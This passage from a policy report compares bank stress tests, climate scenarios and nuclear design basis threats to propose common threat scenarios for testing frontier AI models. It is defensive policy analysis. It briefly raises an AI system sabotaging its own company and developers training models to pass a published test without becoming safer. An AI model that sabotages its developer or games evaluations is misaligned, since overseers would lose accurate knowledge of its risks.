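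Public assessments may therefore lead developers towards well-known threats, because those are the ones officials can describe publicly. A government could brief a few employees with security clearance, but then the company couldn't fully explain its threat model in public. In the hospital case, the company might raise its estimate of attackers' chance of success from 5% to 7% after a briefing and be unable to say why. An outsider might reasonably suspect it chose the higher baseline to make its model's contribution look smaller.

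### When governments and developers cite each other

When a government assessment agrees with a company's, it isn't always independent confirmation, because sometimes both rely on the same test. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns organisations about frontier models and describes Mythos Preview's ability to find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. It introduces this description with "Anthropic says". The agency is open about its source, and passing on credible warnings quickly is part of its job. But it would be a problem if a developer then cited the agency as independent evidence of what such models can do.

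The danger of circular evidence is more general in the international review. Bengio and colleagues rely on security analyses by AI companies for part of their evidence that attackers use AI in real operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. A developer that cited the review for either point would partly be citing itself and its competitors. Leaving this evidence out would still make the review worse, because companies are often the only ones who can see how people use their models.

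Five of the Forum's six members, all except Amazon, were among the organisations that reviewed the draft. The independent writers kept control of the content, so this doesn't show that companies shaped the conclusions. The AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat, which is a reason not to count the review and the institute's own publications as completely separate sources.

Counting one test twice can change a conclusion considerably. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model gives amateurs serious help in attacking hospitals. A company then reports a positive test result that is four times as likely if the model gives such help as if it doesn't. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. If a government runs its own equally good and independent test and also gets a positive result, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the government only restates the company's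 result, the chance should stay at 50%, and a reader who mistook the restatement for a new test would be 30 percentage points too confident.

Government assessments can also understate a risk. If a company's test misses a danger and a government repeats the finding, other developers may see official support for a weak threat model. Independent work helps prevent this, and the institute writes its own questions, builds its own simulated networks and runs studies with human participants. But when it tests a model against a company's own threshold, it mainly checks whether the model has crossed that threshold, which the company may have set in the wrong place.

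Developers could show where government claims rest on the same evidence by tracing each claim to its source. An entry for the hospital attack might record that officials ranked its severity, intelligence analysts assessed the criminals' use of AI, and a company measured the model's abilities. If the severity ranking also relied on the company's test, readers would know to count that test only once.

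## What do common stress scenarios in banking and climate finance show?

Large American banks have to take account of scenarios that their government writes, whereas no AI company has to use the UK's risk register. In most years since 2009, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has invented a severe recession and estimated how the country's largest banks would fare in it. These stress tests are a long-running example of what this report calls a reference scenario, and they have had both successes and failures. Central banks have since written common scenarios for climate change, where, as with AI, past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

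### One recession for 32 banks

The Fed's 2026 scenario is a global recession with steep falls in property and share prices. Regulators describe it with 28 variables, according to Reg Report's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026). The table shows seven of them, from the Federal Reserve's *Introduction* (2026) to its results, beside the 2025 figures.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
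|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises 5.9 points to 10% | Rises 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output | Falls 7.8% | Falls 4.6% |
| House prices | Fall 33% | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 30% | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Fall 50% | Fall 58% |
| Interest rate on 3-month government debt | Falls 4.3 points to 0.1% | Falls 3.6 points to 0.1% |
| Interest rate on 10-year government debt | Falls 3.3 points to 1.0% | Falls 1.8 points to 2.3% |

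Neither scenario is a forecast. The banks supply data on their loans and finances, and the Fed feeds these and the scenario into its own models, as the Federal Reserve's *Background* (2026) explains. The models project each bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters. The Fed then calculates how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, the bank would have left. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio:

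CET1 ratio = highest-quality capital / assets weighted by their risk.

In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), First Citizens came closest to the regulatory minimum capital ratio of 4.5%. The Fed projected that the bank would earn $6.5 billion after expenses but lose $14.7 billion, almost all of it on loans. The resulting $8.2 billion loss would help push its capital ratio down from 11.2% to 6.7%. In the same recession, American Express would earn $41.9 billion after expenses and lose $30.4 billion, so it would still make a profit. Because the Fed applied the same recession and models to both companies, readers can attribute the difference to their businesses, which nobody can yet do with two AI developers' risk reports.

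Together the 32 banks would lose $708 billion, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering. The results normally help set how much capital each bank must hold, but they didn't in 2026, because the Fed was keeping the existing requirements until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. The results are harder to compare between years than between banks. Only 22 banks took part in 2025, and the Fed warns that the two years' totals aren't fully comparable.

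The first test, in 2009, had more dramatic effects. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, recalled that ten of the 19 banks had to raise $75 billion between them. He credited the published results with restoring confidence during the financial crisis. But the government had also promised capital to banks that failed the test and couldn't raise money privately, which helped make the results credible. An AI developer that failed a common scenario would have no such help, so its regulator might hesitate to announce the failure.

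### Who should run the models?

The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, instead gives every bank the same scenario and written method, but the banks project their losses with their own models. The method limits their freedom by, for example, requiring them to assume that their balance sheets neither grow nor shrink, and supervisors challenge projections that look too favourable. A bank usually knows its own loans better than a supervisor does, but it also benefits from a low loss estimate, and two banks' models can rate the same loans differently.

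The choice would be similar in the hospital case. Under the American approach, one evaluator would test every developer's model on the same simulated hospital network. Under the European approach, each developer would run the test itself, following common instructions. Using one evaluator gives more comparable results, but any mistake it makes affects every developer. When developers run the test themselves, one may notice something the others missed, but one may also test less thoroughly.

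Banks and supervisors can use a shared scenario alongside scenarios specific to each bank. According to Bernanke, American banks in 2013 had to estimate their losses under the Fed's scenario and also write scenarios that captured their own particular risks. The banks published some of their estimates, so investors could compare them with the Fed's. A large gap between a bank's estimate and the Fed's would give supervisors a reason to ask questions, even if nobody yet knew which was wrong.

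### The interest-rate risk that the scenarios left out

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after a rapid rise in interest rates. It owned a lot of older, lower-paying bonds, which lose market value when rates rise. It sold some at a loss, and alarmed depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Fed's main stress scenarios in the preceding years had been recessions with low or falling interest rates, in which such bonds tend to keep or gain value.

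The Fed had not yet put this bank through the supervisory test, so a better scenario would not have directly revealed the bank's problems. But the banks that did take the test learned little from it about rising rates. The main scenario for 2026 still assumed falling rates, and the Fed projected $42.6 billion of "other comprehensive income", an accounting item that includes gains on bonds that banks could sell.

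The assumption of falling interest rates makes sense in a recession, when central banks usually cut them. One scenario can't have rates fall and rise sharply at the same time, so supervisors would need a second one to test a sharp rise. Feldberg and Metrick recommend in *Stress Tests and Policy* that, outside a crisis, supervisors use severe scenarios to learn about emerging risks, including those outside traditional banks.

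A reverse stress test assumes that a bank has failed and asks what could have caused the failure, whereas an ordinary test starts with a scenario such as a recession and calculates the losses. Supervisors in the UK and the EU expect banks to do both. Silicon Valley Bank might have started by asking what could leave it without cash within a week. One answer is most large depositors leaving at once, which they might do if they learned of a big loss. Rising interest rates would cause such a loss on the bank's bonds. The bank would therefore have identified interest rates as a risk without anybody having to name them at the start.

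AI developers already do something similar when they start from a catastrophe and work back to what a model would have to do, which is one of the two approaches that the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining. A developer that starts with hundreds of hospitals losing their records on the same day would soon identify the supplier they share, and then attackers skilled enough to break into it. A common scenario about five amateurs and one hospital network would not lead the developer to consider either. However, reverse tests are hard to compare, because each developer may find a different route to disaster. They also depend on how imaginative the testers are.

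### When everyone prepares for the same test

Bernanke's 2013 speech contains the best-known warning about common models. He said that if the Fed published its models in full, banks might see less benefit in maintaining their own and simply adopt the Fed's, which would make the test easier to pass. Because all models have blind spots, he feared a "model monoculture" in which a single failure could affect every bank. He was predicting how banks would respond and offered no evidence that they had already done so.

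In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the losses projected for 18 banks in 2013 and 2014, broken down by type of loan. The correlation between the two years was 0.99, where 1 means that one year's figures predict the next year's perfectly. This is partly because the biggest banks lose the most dollars every year. When losses were measured as a percentage of loans, the correlation was 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs. The share prices of banks with worse results also showed no clear reaction, which suggests that investors learned little from the announced losses.

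Their comparison of two scenarios from the same year is more troubling, because it shows that the Fed in effect ran one scenario at two levels of severity. In 2014 the Fed published results for an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. Each had 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt banks in different ways. Yet for the average bank, loss rates in one scenario explained 96% of the variation in loss rates in the other. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little more than 25% higher in the severely adverse scenario across all types of loan.

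Results can be predictable and still be right, because a bank whose loans hardly change in a year should have similar projected losses. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks that can predict the results could arrange their business to pass one known test while taking on risks that the test doesn't measure. They didn't show that banks had done this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes much further and wants legislation to stop regulators from using risk models at all. It argues that the Fed's tests suppress variety in how banks manage risk and expose the whole financial system to weaknesses in the Fed's models.

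Glasserman and Tangirala's own remedies are milder. Supervisors could write scenarios that differ in kind, use more scenarios, or model how one bank's trouble spreads to others. The first would be easy for AI developers to adopt. If a second hospital scenario only made the criminals slightly more skilled, the developers' models would probably rank in much the same order as before. A scenario in which an AI system sabotages its own company would be more likely to change the ranking. The scenario writers could check this by calculating the same correlations, and replace any scenario whose results can be predicted from another's.

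### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed until they failed

Congress set up Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support the US mortgage market by buying and guaranteeing home loans. In 1992 it created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base one of their capital requirements on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test. Prominent economists concluded that if the two companies met its standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

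Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held more capital than their regulator's stress test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found several faults.

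The worst problem with OFHEO's stress test was that the agency never updated its model. It had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default, and it kept those estimates while lending practices changed. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the test but by almost 18% in reality, and the test had them rising slightly for the first ten quarters, when new loans are most at risk.

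The test also had a "no new business" rule, so it covered only the mortgages that the companies already had and left out later loans. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A government audit office had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

Frame and colleagues calculated what a better test would have found. A model with regular updates and extra information, such as borrowers' credit scores, would have shown a shortage of capital about a year earlier. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, it would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. The second result relies on hindsight, since few people expected prices to fall so far. Frame and colleagues accept this, and say that a scenario milder than what later happened doesn't by itself prove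 that a test was bad. The old model is harder to excuse, because just re-estimating it with newer data greatly improved its predictions.

They suggest two reasons why OFHEO didn't change the model. The law required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to apply it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter in a regulation. Changing them would have been slow. The companies were also politically powerful. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year.

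A common AI scenario written into a regulation could get stuck in the same way, and it would go out of date much faster. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year, so even annual updates might be too slow for the parts of a scenario that describe what AI can do.

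The "no new business" rule also has an AI equivalent, because a model may gain better tools or more computing power after the developer has tested it. A common method would need rules for which later changes the first test covers and which require a new test.

### Should supervisors publish their models?

The Fed is now moving towards the openness that Bernanke resisted. In October 2025 it asked for comments on its stress test models, proposed changes to them and how it designs scenarios, and proposed to disclose more in future rounds. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that public feedback would let it correct deficiencies in the models, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, argues that outsiders need to see the assumptions because changing them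 could significantly change the results.

OFHEO's experience supports the case against full disclosure. Frame and colleagues write that disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could calculate their capital requirement in advance, had less reason to invest in their own risk management, and could have taken on risks that the model measured badly. But OFHEO also never updated the model it published. A supervisor that published its model and revised it every year would give banks less time to exploit a weakness and outsiders more chance to report one.

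Timing can also limit gaming. The 2026 test started from the banks' position at the end of 2025, and the Fed issued the final scenario in February, so banks could not improve their results by rearranging their loans after seeing it. But the Fed now publishes a draft scenario for comment, which gives banks an earlier look. An AI evaluator could similarly have each developer submit a fixed version of its model and safeguards before the evaluator releases the test details.

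Publishing a test scenario in full would be riskier for AI than for banking. Banks and AI developers can both game a published test. A developer could, for example, train its model to refuse requests that look like the published hospital test without making it any safer against a slightly different attack. Publishing an AI scenario has a further risk, because a detailed scenario for attacking a hospital might help attackers. An evaluator would therefore probably keep the simulated network and the exact tasks private.

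### How central banks build climate scenarios

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a voluntary group of 147 central banks and supervisors. Its climate scenarios describe how the economy might develop under different climate policies. In "Net Zero 2050" governments act early, in "Delayed Transition" they act late, and in "Current Policies" they keep only their existing policies.

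The NGFS links several models to produce the figures, as its technical documentation (2022) describes. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and emissions, calculate how emissions change over time. Simplified climate models estimate the resulting warming, and a damage function converts the changes in climate into lost economic output. A model of the wider economy then produces figures that a bank can use.

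Central banks, supervisors and commercial banks use the scenarios to examine climate risk. *New NGFS scenarios*, by economists at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, discusses what the 2024 edition implied for energy costs and inflation. The Fed left the network in January 2025, according to *A huge retraction the usual playbook and reason for optimism*, from AEI, an American think tank critical of the NGFS.

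Climate scenarios resemble AI threat models more than the Fed's recession scenarios do, because they also involve conditions nobody has observed, such as an economy under three degrees of warming. The damage function, which estimates economic losses from warming, has to extrapolate from past weather. A mistake in it affects every result that depends on it.

### The retracted damage estimate

In April 2024 *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They used about 40 years of data from some 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. Seven months later the NGFS adopted their damage function for the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios.

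The network had scientific reasons for the change. Its previous function used only average temperature, according to the NGFS (2024). The new one added temperature variability and several measures of rainfall, and it let a climate shock reduce output for up to ten years. The estimated loss in global output in 2050, compared with a world without climate change or climate policy, rose from between 2% and 5% in the previous edition to between 7% and 15% in the new one, depending on the scenario. The NGFS warned users that the estimates were highly uncertain, and it plotted the old and new functions on the same chart, so a careful reader could see how much the estimates depended on the choice of function.

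In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study, which had projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100. One found that the results depended heavily on a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 were inaccurate. Without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell to 23%, according to *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025). The other critique found that the study's margins of error were probably too narrow. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economies, so the study's 1,600 regions were not fully independent evidence.

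Kotz and his colleagues broadly agreed with the criticisms and corrected their work. Their estimate of lost income by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, as Fox News reported. The range around it widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, according to the retraction note reproduced by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2025). *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and Kotz and his colleagues retracted the study on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for peer review.

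The two sets of figures measure different things, though they look contradictory. The critics removed one country from the data to test how fragile the result was, and looked as far ahead as 2100. The paper's revised analysis corrected that country's data, used a different method and looked at the middle of the century. A bank that needed only a rough figure for 2050 might not have been far wrong, but one that relied on the narrow range or on projections for the distant future could have been badly misled.

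The NGFS had posted a disclaimer in August, before the retraction. Afterward, the NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account but did not withdraw the edition. It pointed out that its short-term scenarios and most figures for the cost of climate policy didn't use the study. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026. Users of the long-term scenarios therefore faced about a year with a current edition that contained a retracted estimate.

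Before the retraction, some critics had objected to relying on one study. Pielke, in *Too Big to Fail*, quotes a critique that challenges the NGFS's choice of a single paper when researchers disagreed so widely. It cites a test of 800 plausible damage functions, whose results ranged from large economic benefits to large losses. If the NGFS had published full results from two or three functions, users would have had more work, but a bank would have noticed if its conclusion held under only one.

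Openness helped because outside researchers could re-examine the study's data and find the problem, which they could not have done with a secret model. This is the best argument for what Bowman wants to do at the Fed. But sharing spread the mistake before anyone found it, and the corrections then had to reach every user.

### The tipping points that were left out

Other critics think the NGFS scenarios make climate change look too mild. In 2023 the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, working with the University of Exeter, criticised financial climate scenarios for leaving out tipping points. Past a tipping point, part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse, as when an ice sheet collapses. A bank that used such a scenario could conclude that a very hot world would cost it little. The NGFS acknowledged in its 2024 edition that its estimates excluded some tipping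 points and effects such as migration, and that actual losses could be worse.

Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk in financial markets, objects in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* to the assumption that damage grows smoothly as temperatures rise. The scenarios could therefore have overstated the damage because of an error in the data for Uzbekistan and understated it by omitting abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. These faults don't reliably cancel out. Researchers could find the error by checking the data, but the omission is harder to fix because there are no economic data on an ice sheet collapsing in the modern world.

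Critics often make a similar complaint about AI threat models: an expert can check whether a hospital scenario uses a realistic success rate, but may never notice that the developer left out a whole kind of attack. A common scenario should therefore come with a list of deliberate exclusions, as the NGFS scenarios do. The list needs to be prominent because many users will take only the numbers.

Common scenarios can also remain in use after they stop being plausible. Climate researchers have long used RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. In a 2026 paper, the researchers responsible for the next set of climate scenarios wrote that such high emission levels "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, concludes that tens of thousands of studies rest on "a foundation of sand". His conclusion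 goes further than the researchers' statement, because a scenario that was once plausible can become implausible as the world changes. But anyone who reuses one of those studies now has to check which scenario it used.

### What an AI stress test could borrow

An outside body could write a severe version of the hospital scenario and have every developer report its own results. The table uses the invented figures from earlier for an ordinary year. In the severe version, attempts double and each successful attack does more harm.

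| | Ordinary year | Severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 200 |
| Harm per success | $20 million | $30 million |
| Rise in success rate because of the model | 3 points | 3 points |
| Added harm without safeguards | $60 million | $180 million |
| Added harm if safeguards work in 60% of attempts | $24 million | $72 million |
| Safeguards needed to keep added harm to $30 million | 50% | About 83% |

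The developer would pass in an ordinary year but fail under stress, which would show that its safeguards leave little room for a sudden rise in attacks. The regulator would also have to decide whether $30 million is a reasonable limit in a severe year. For comparison, banks face the same 4.5% minimum in the Fed's recession scenario as in normal times.

Campos and colleagues' framework, described earlier, comes close to this design, and its risk tolerance serves the same purpose as the minimum capital ratio. But each developer would still write its own scenarios.

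Banking also has a rule about severity that AI developers could copy. Bernanke said that the hypothetical recession in the Fed's stress test should stay severe even when the economy is strong, because banks should prepare in good times. Without such a rule, whoever writes an AI scenario might make it milder after a quiet year, just as more capable models were coming out.

### What AI doesn't have

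First, an AI stress test would lack a history of losses. By 2013 the Fed was using data on more than 350 million consumer loans. Borrowers default every month, so the Fed can check its models against what happens. Even with data like these, OFHEO's old model was wrong by a factor of four to five. The three-point rise in the hospital table is not based on any data. An AI stress test could rank models by their performance on the same test, but its dollar figures would deserve much less trust than a bank's.

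AI also lacks agreed variables. Unemployment means the same thing to every bank, and official statisticians publish it every month. An AI scenario could set the number of attacks and the value of a hospital's records, but attackers' skill has no standard unit, and developers use three different terms for someone with a science degree. They would need a common vocabulary before they could agree on a variable.

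Another difficulty is that attackers can choose between models. If one developer improves its safeguards, some attackers will move to a competitor's model, which will then face more attempts. Banks also affect each other in a crisis, which is why Glasserman and Tangirala want tests to include such effects. A test that examined each AI model separately would miss the attackers' move from one model to another.

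The last gap is that AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Hirtle's *The past and future of supervisory stress testing design* explains that once the Fed had chosen capital ratios as its measure, many other decisions followed, such as projecting revenue as well as losses. No comparable measure combines the danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage, so a regulator of AI developers would have to set several limits and defend each one.

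Capital also protects a bank against causes of loss that the scenario left out. Bernanke gave this as a reason for holding plenty of it, since unforeseen events are inevitable. A dollar of capital covers a loss on credit cards as well as one on mortgages, whereas a safeguard that stops a model from helping with ransomware does nothing when someone asks for help with a virus. The nearest AI equivalent might be the ability to restrict or withdraw a model quickly, which could limit many kinds of harm, including some that no scenario describes. A developer loses most of that ability once it releases the model's weights publicly.

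## What does the nuclear design basis threat show about a government-issued adversary?

A design basis threat is a nuclear regulator's description of the numbers, training, weapons and tactics that a nuclear site must be able to defend against. It is a legally binding reference adversary. The operator of each power station has to work out what that attacker could do there, whereas central banks write a disaster scenario and work out each bank's losses themselves. American regulations have contained a design basis threat since 1979, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States.

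### From intelligence to a duty

The International Atomic Energy Agency describes the method in its nonbinding 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. They consider at least 20 characteristics of each, including motive, funding, skill with explosives, willingness to die and knowledge of the site's layout. They should also consider credible abilities that nobody has demonstrated yet, which MITRE's ATT&CK collection of attack techniques leaves out.

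Officials then decide which of these attackers matter for nuclear sites. The IAEA warns them against excluding an attacker on the grounds that existing fences and guards would stop it. An operator could later remove those defenses, since nothing in the written threat would require them. Officials also shouldn't combine the worst features of several groups into one attacker, because the combination has to be realistic. They should record their reason for excluding any attacker and reconsider if new information undermines it.

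In the next step, which is openly political, officials can make the attacker stronger to allow for uncertainty, or weaker because the defences would cost society too much. They also set a level of ability above which the government, not the operator, has the main responsibility for stopping the attack. A design basis threat therefore marks where a company's duty ends, rather than estimating the worst likely attack, and it only makes sense if somebody else takes responsibility for stronger attackers.

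The operator then writes attack scenarios for its own site, in cooperation with the regulator, and designs defences against them. The government specifies the adversary but not the scenarios, because sites with different buildings and roads need different ones. For less dangerous materials, the IAEA describes a simpler approach in which the regulator keeps the threat information to itself and tells operators which protections to install. This requires less expertise from the operator, but an operator that doesn't know what threat a protection is meant to stop can't notice that the protection doesn't suit its site.

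### The public and secret parts of the American threat

Part of the American design basis threat is public in section 73.1 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*. In July 2026, that section described well-trained attackers, some with military skills, who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances. They carry explosives and automatic weapons with silencers. An employee may help them by passing on information or by joining the violence. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, an internal threat and a cyberattack.

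The public text of the design basis threat doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. Such details are in "adversary characteristics documents" that only authorised people can see (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Design Basis Threat*, 2005). Operators must defend against the whole description with "high assurance" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007).

An AI regulator could divide a description of the hospital attackers in the same way, much as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers divide the results of biological safety tests. But secrecy causes problems even in a mature system. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to reassure people about security at the plants.

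### How the attackers lost some of their weapons

The NRC revised the design basis threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its threat assessment staff used intelligence reports to recommend changes, and the commissioners made the final decision by majority vote. The new version included more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The industry estimated that security improvements since September 2001 had cost over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million for each of the country's 65 sites.

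In January 2003 the staff had sent a draft to the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association) and to other agencies and state governments. The table follows the main elements through the process, as GAO reconstructed it.

| Element | Industry's objection | Staff's final advice | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None listed | Increase it to within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
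| Vehicle bomb | The size was improbable, and some sites lacked land for distant barriers | Reduce it to the size the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Drop several, keep others | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Keep | Kept, but employee screening could count as reducing the likelihood |
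| Weight each attacker carries | None listed | Set a limit that allows for speed | Lowered the limit |

NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed their advice after further analysis of the intelligence, not because the industry objected. GAO did not claim to have disproved this, but it concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence, because the same people were analysing intelligence and hearing complaints about cost at the same time. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in testimony to Congress and called the industry's influence inappropriate.

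The commissioners' decision on the two weapons is stronger evidence that something other than intelligence shaped the design basis threat. The staff had reported that one had been found in caches inside the United States, and that the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner accepted that the data showed an increased possibility of their use but asked whether a private security force could reasonably defend against them. The Department of Energy, which protects its own radiological sites, included several weapons that the NRC left out.

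Asking what a private company can be expected to stop is reasonable, and GAO agreed that the commissioners should do so. But it objected that they had no explicit criteria, so nobody could check whether they had based their decision on cost, feasibility or something else. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO still recommended writing criteria, and also having a different office consult the industry. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it planned to keep the initial analysis of intelligence separate from such consultations in future.

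Similar pressure would affect a government-issued description of criminals who attack hospitals. Suppose the government must choose whether to describe a group with $10,000 or one with $50,000, which can buy better access to hospital networks. These numbers are invented, and the number of attempts, the harm per success and the $30 million limit are the same as in the earlier examples.

| Group's budget | Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Added harm before safeguards | Safeguards must work in |
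|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 8% | $60 million | 50% of attempts |
| $50,000 | 6% | 12% | $120 million | 75% of attempts |

A developer whose safeguards work 60% of the time would pass against the poorer group but fail against the richer one, so it would have a strong reason to argue that $50,000 is unrealistic, and it might be right. The government could protect itself by publishing the analysts' original recommendation next to the final figure and explaining any difference.

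### Enemy states and aircraft

NRC regulations don't require American plants to defend against an "enemy of the United States". This exclusion dates from 1967 and was a response to fears that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). In 2003 the commissioners didn't apply the exclusion to al-Qaeda.

The exclusion concerned who the attackers are, but it still influenced the debate about what weapons they might carry. The industry argued that some of the proposed weapons would indicate that the attacker was an enemy of the United States, and one commissioner said the same of the two weapons that the commission removed. Similarly, if a regulator told AI developers not to worry about foreign intelligence services, a company might dismiss any attack that uses a previously unknown software flaw as the work of a state, although well-funded criminals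 use such flaws too.

The NRC also left attacks from the air to the government, even though the September 11 hijackers had used aircraft and their original plan had included nuclear plants as targets. Its staff advised against including attackers who enter a plant by air, because they found that the tactic had rarely been used against fixed sites. The commissioners held that private guards can't reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and that stopping an airborne attack is mainly the federal government's job. Plants must still take readily available measures to limit the damage from such an attack.

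The nuclear approach separates a duty to stop an attack from a duty to limit its consequences, and AI regulators could do the same. A developer might not have to defeat a determined foreign intelligence service trying to steal its model, but it could still have to detect the theft, warn the government and keep the most dangerous versions of the model on fewer computers.

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress required the NRC to review its list of threats again and consider 12 factors, including attacks on shipments of spent fuel and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates. The public rule that followed included teams entering from several directions and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress required the NRC only to consider each factor, so the commissioners still decided which ones to include.

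### How mock attacks test the defence

A written description of the adversary lets the regulator stage a realistic test. In the inspections GAO observed, a professional team tried to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment that attackers would have to disable to release radiation. Each inspection usually included three mock attacks over three days, with lasers in place of bullets. The attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Operators with different buildings and guards therefore faced the same adversary, and each had to show that its own plan worked.

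At one plant, the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises. They also reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had already "shot" the attackers by then. GAO called the site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". The operator spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months and then passed a second inspection. A paper review might not have found the problem, because the site's cameras, barriers and bullet-resistant posts looked much like those at other sites.

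A standard adversary can mislead the people who prepare for it. In two of the exercises at the failed inspection, guards left their outer posts once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, which left a hole in the perimeter uncovered. A real group could have brought one more attacker. This was one site, and the NRC reported that plants generally performed well, so the case doesn't show how common the habit was. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a hospital scenario that has exactly five criminals if its monitoring stopped looking for linked accounts after finding the fifth.

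The guards could also guess when the attack would come, because the NRC gave plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice and the attackers usually started soon after the agreed period opened. GAO found that a lapse in secrecy at one inspection might have revealed the planned scenario to guards. The NRC later approved an optional attack that went beyond the design basis threat, but only for operators that volunteered and had clearly beaten the first two attacks. The NRC would have learned how much margin the strongest sites had, but nothing about the weaker ones.

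### Weaker tests against the same adversary

On April 3, 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to phase out agency-led mock attacks on the plants by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will then run the exercises while NRC staff watch. The staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, but after 2028 they will observe one. Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) says the new approach keeps the goals of security inspection while using about half the resources.

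The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective", "ineffective" and "indeterminate" from the results. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the labels had encouraged people to focus on who won, and that both sides would learn more without them. He also said operators would make the exercises more realistic because they know their own buildings better. The NRC will still choose the target.

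Both arguments have some merit, especially since the NRC's own exercises had been predictable. But an operator that helps plan an attack on itself has an incentive to make the attack easier, and outsiders learn less from a test without a verdict. AI developers already run many of their own tests, so if a regulator defined a standard adversary and left the testing to the companies, it would be starting with the arrangement the NRC is moving towards.

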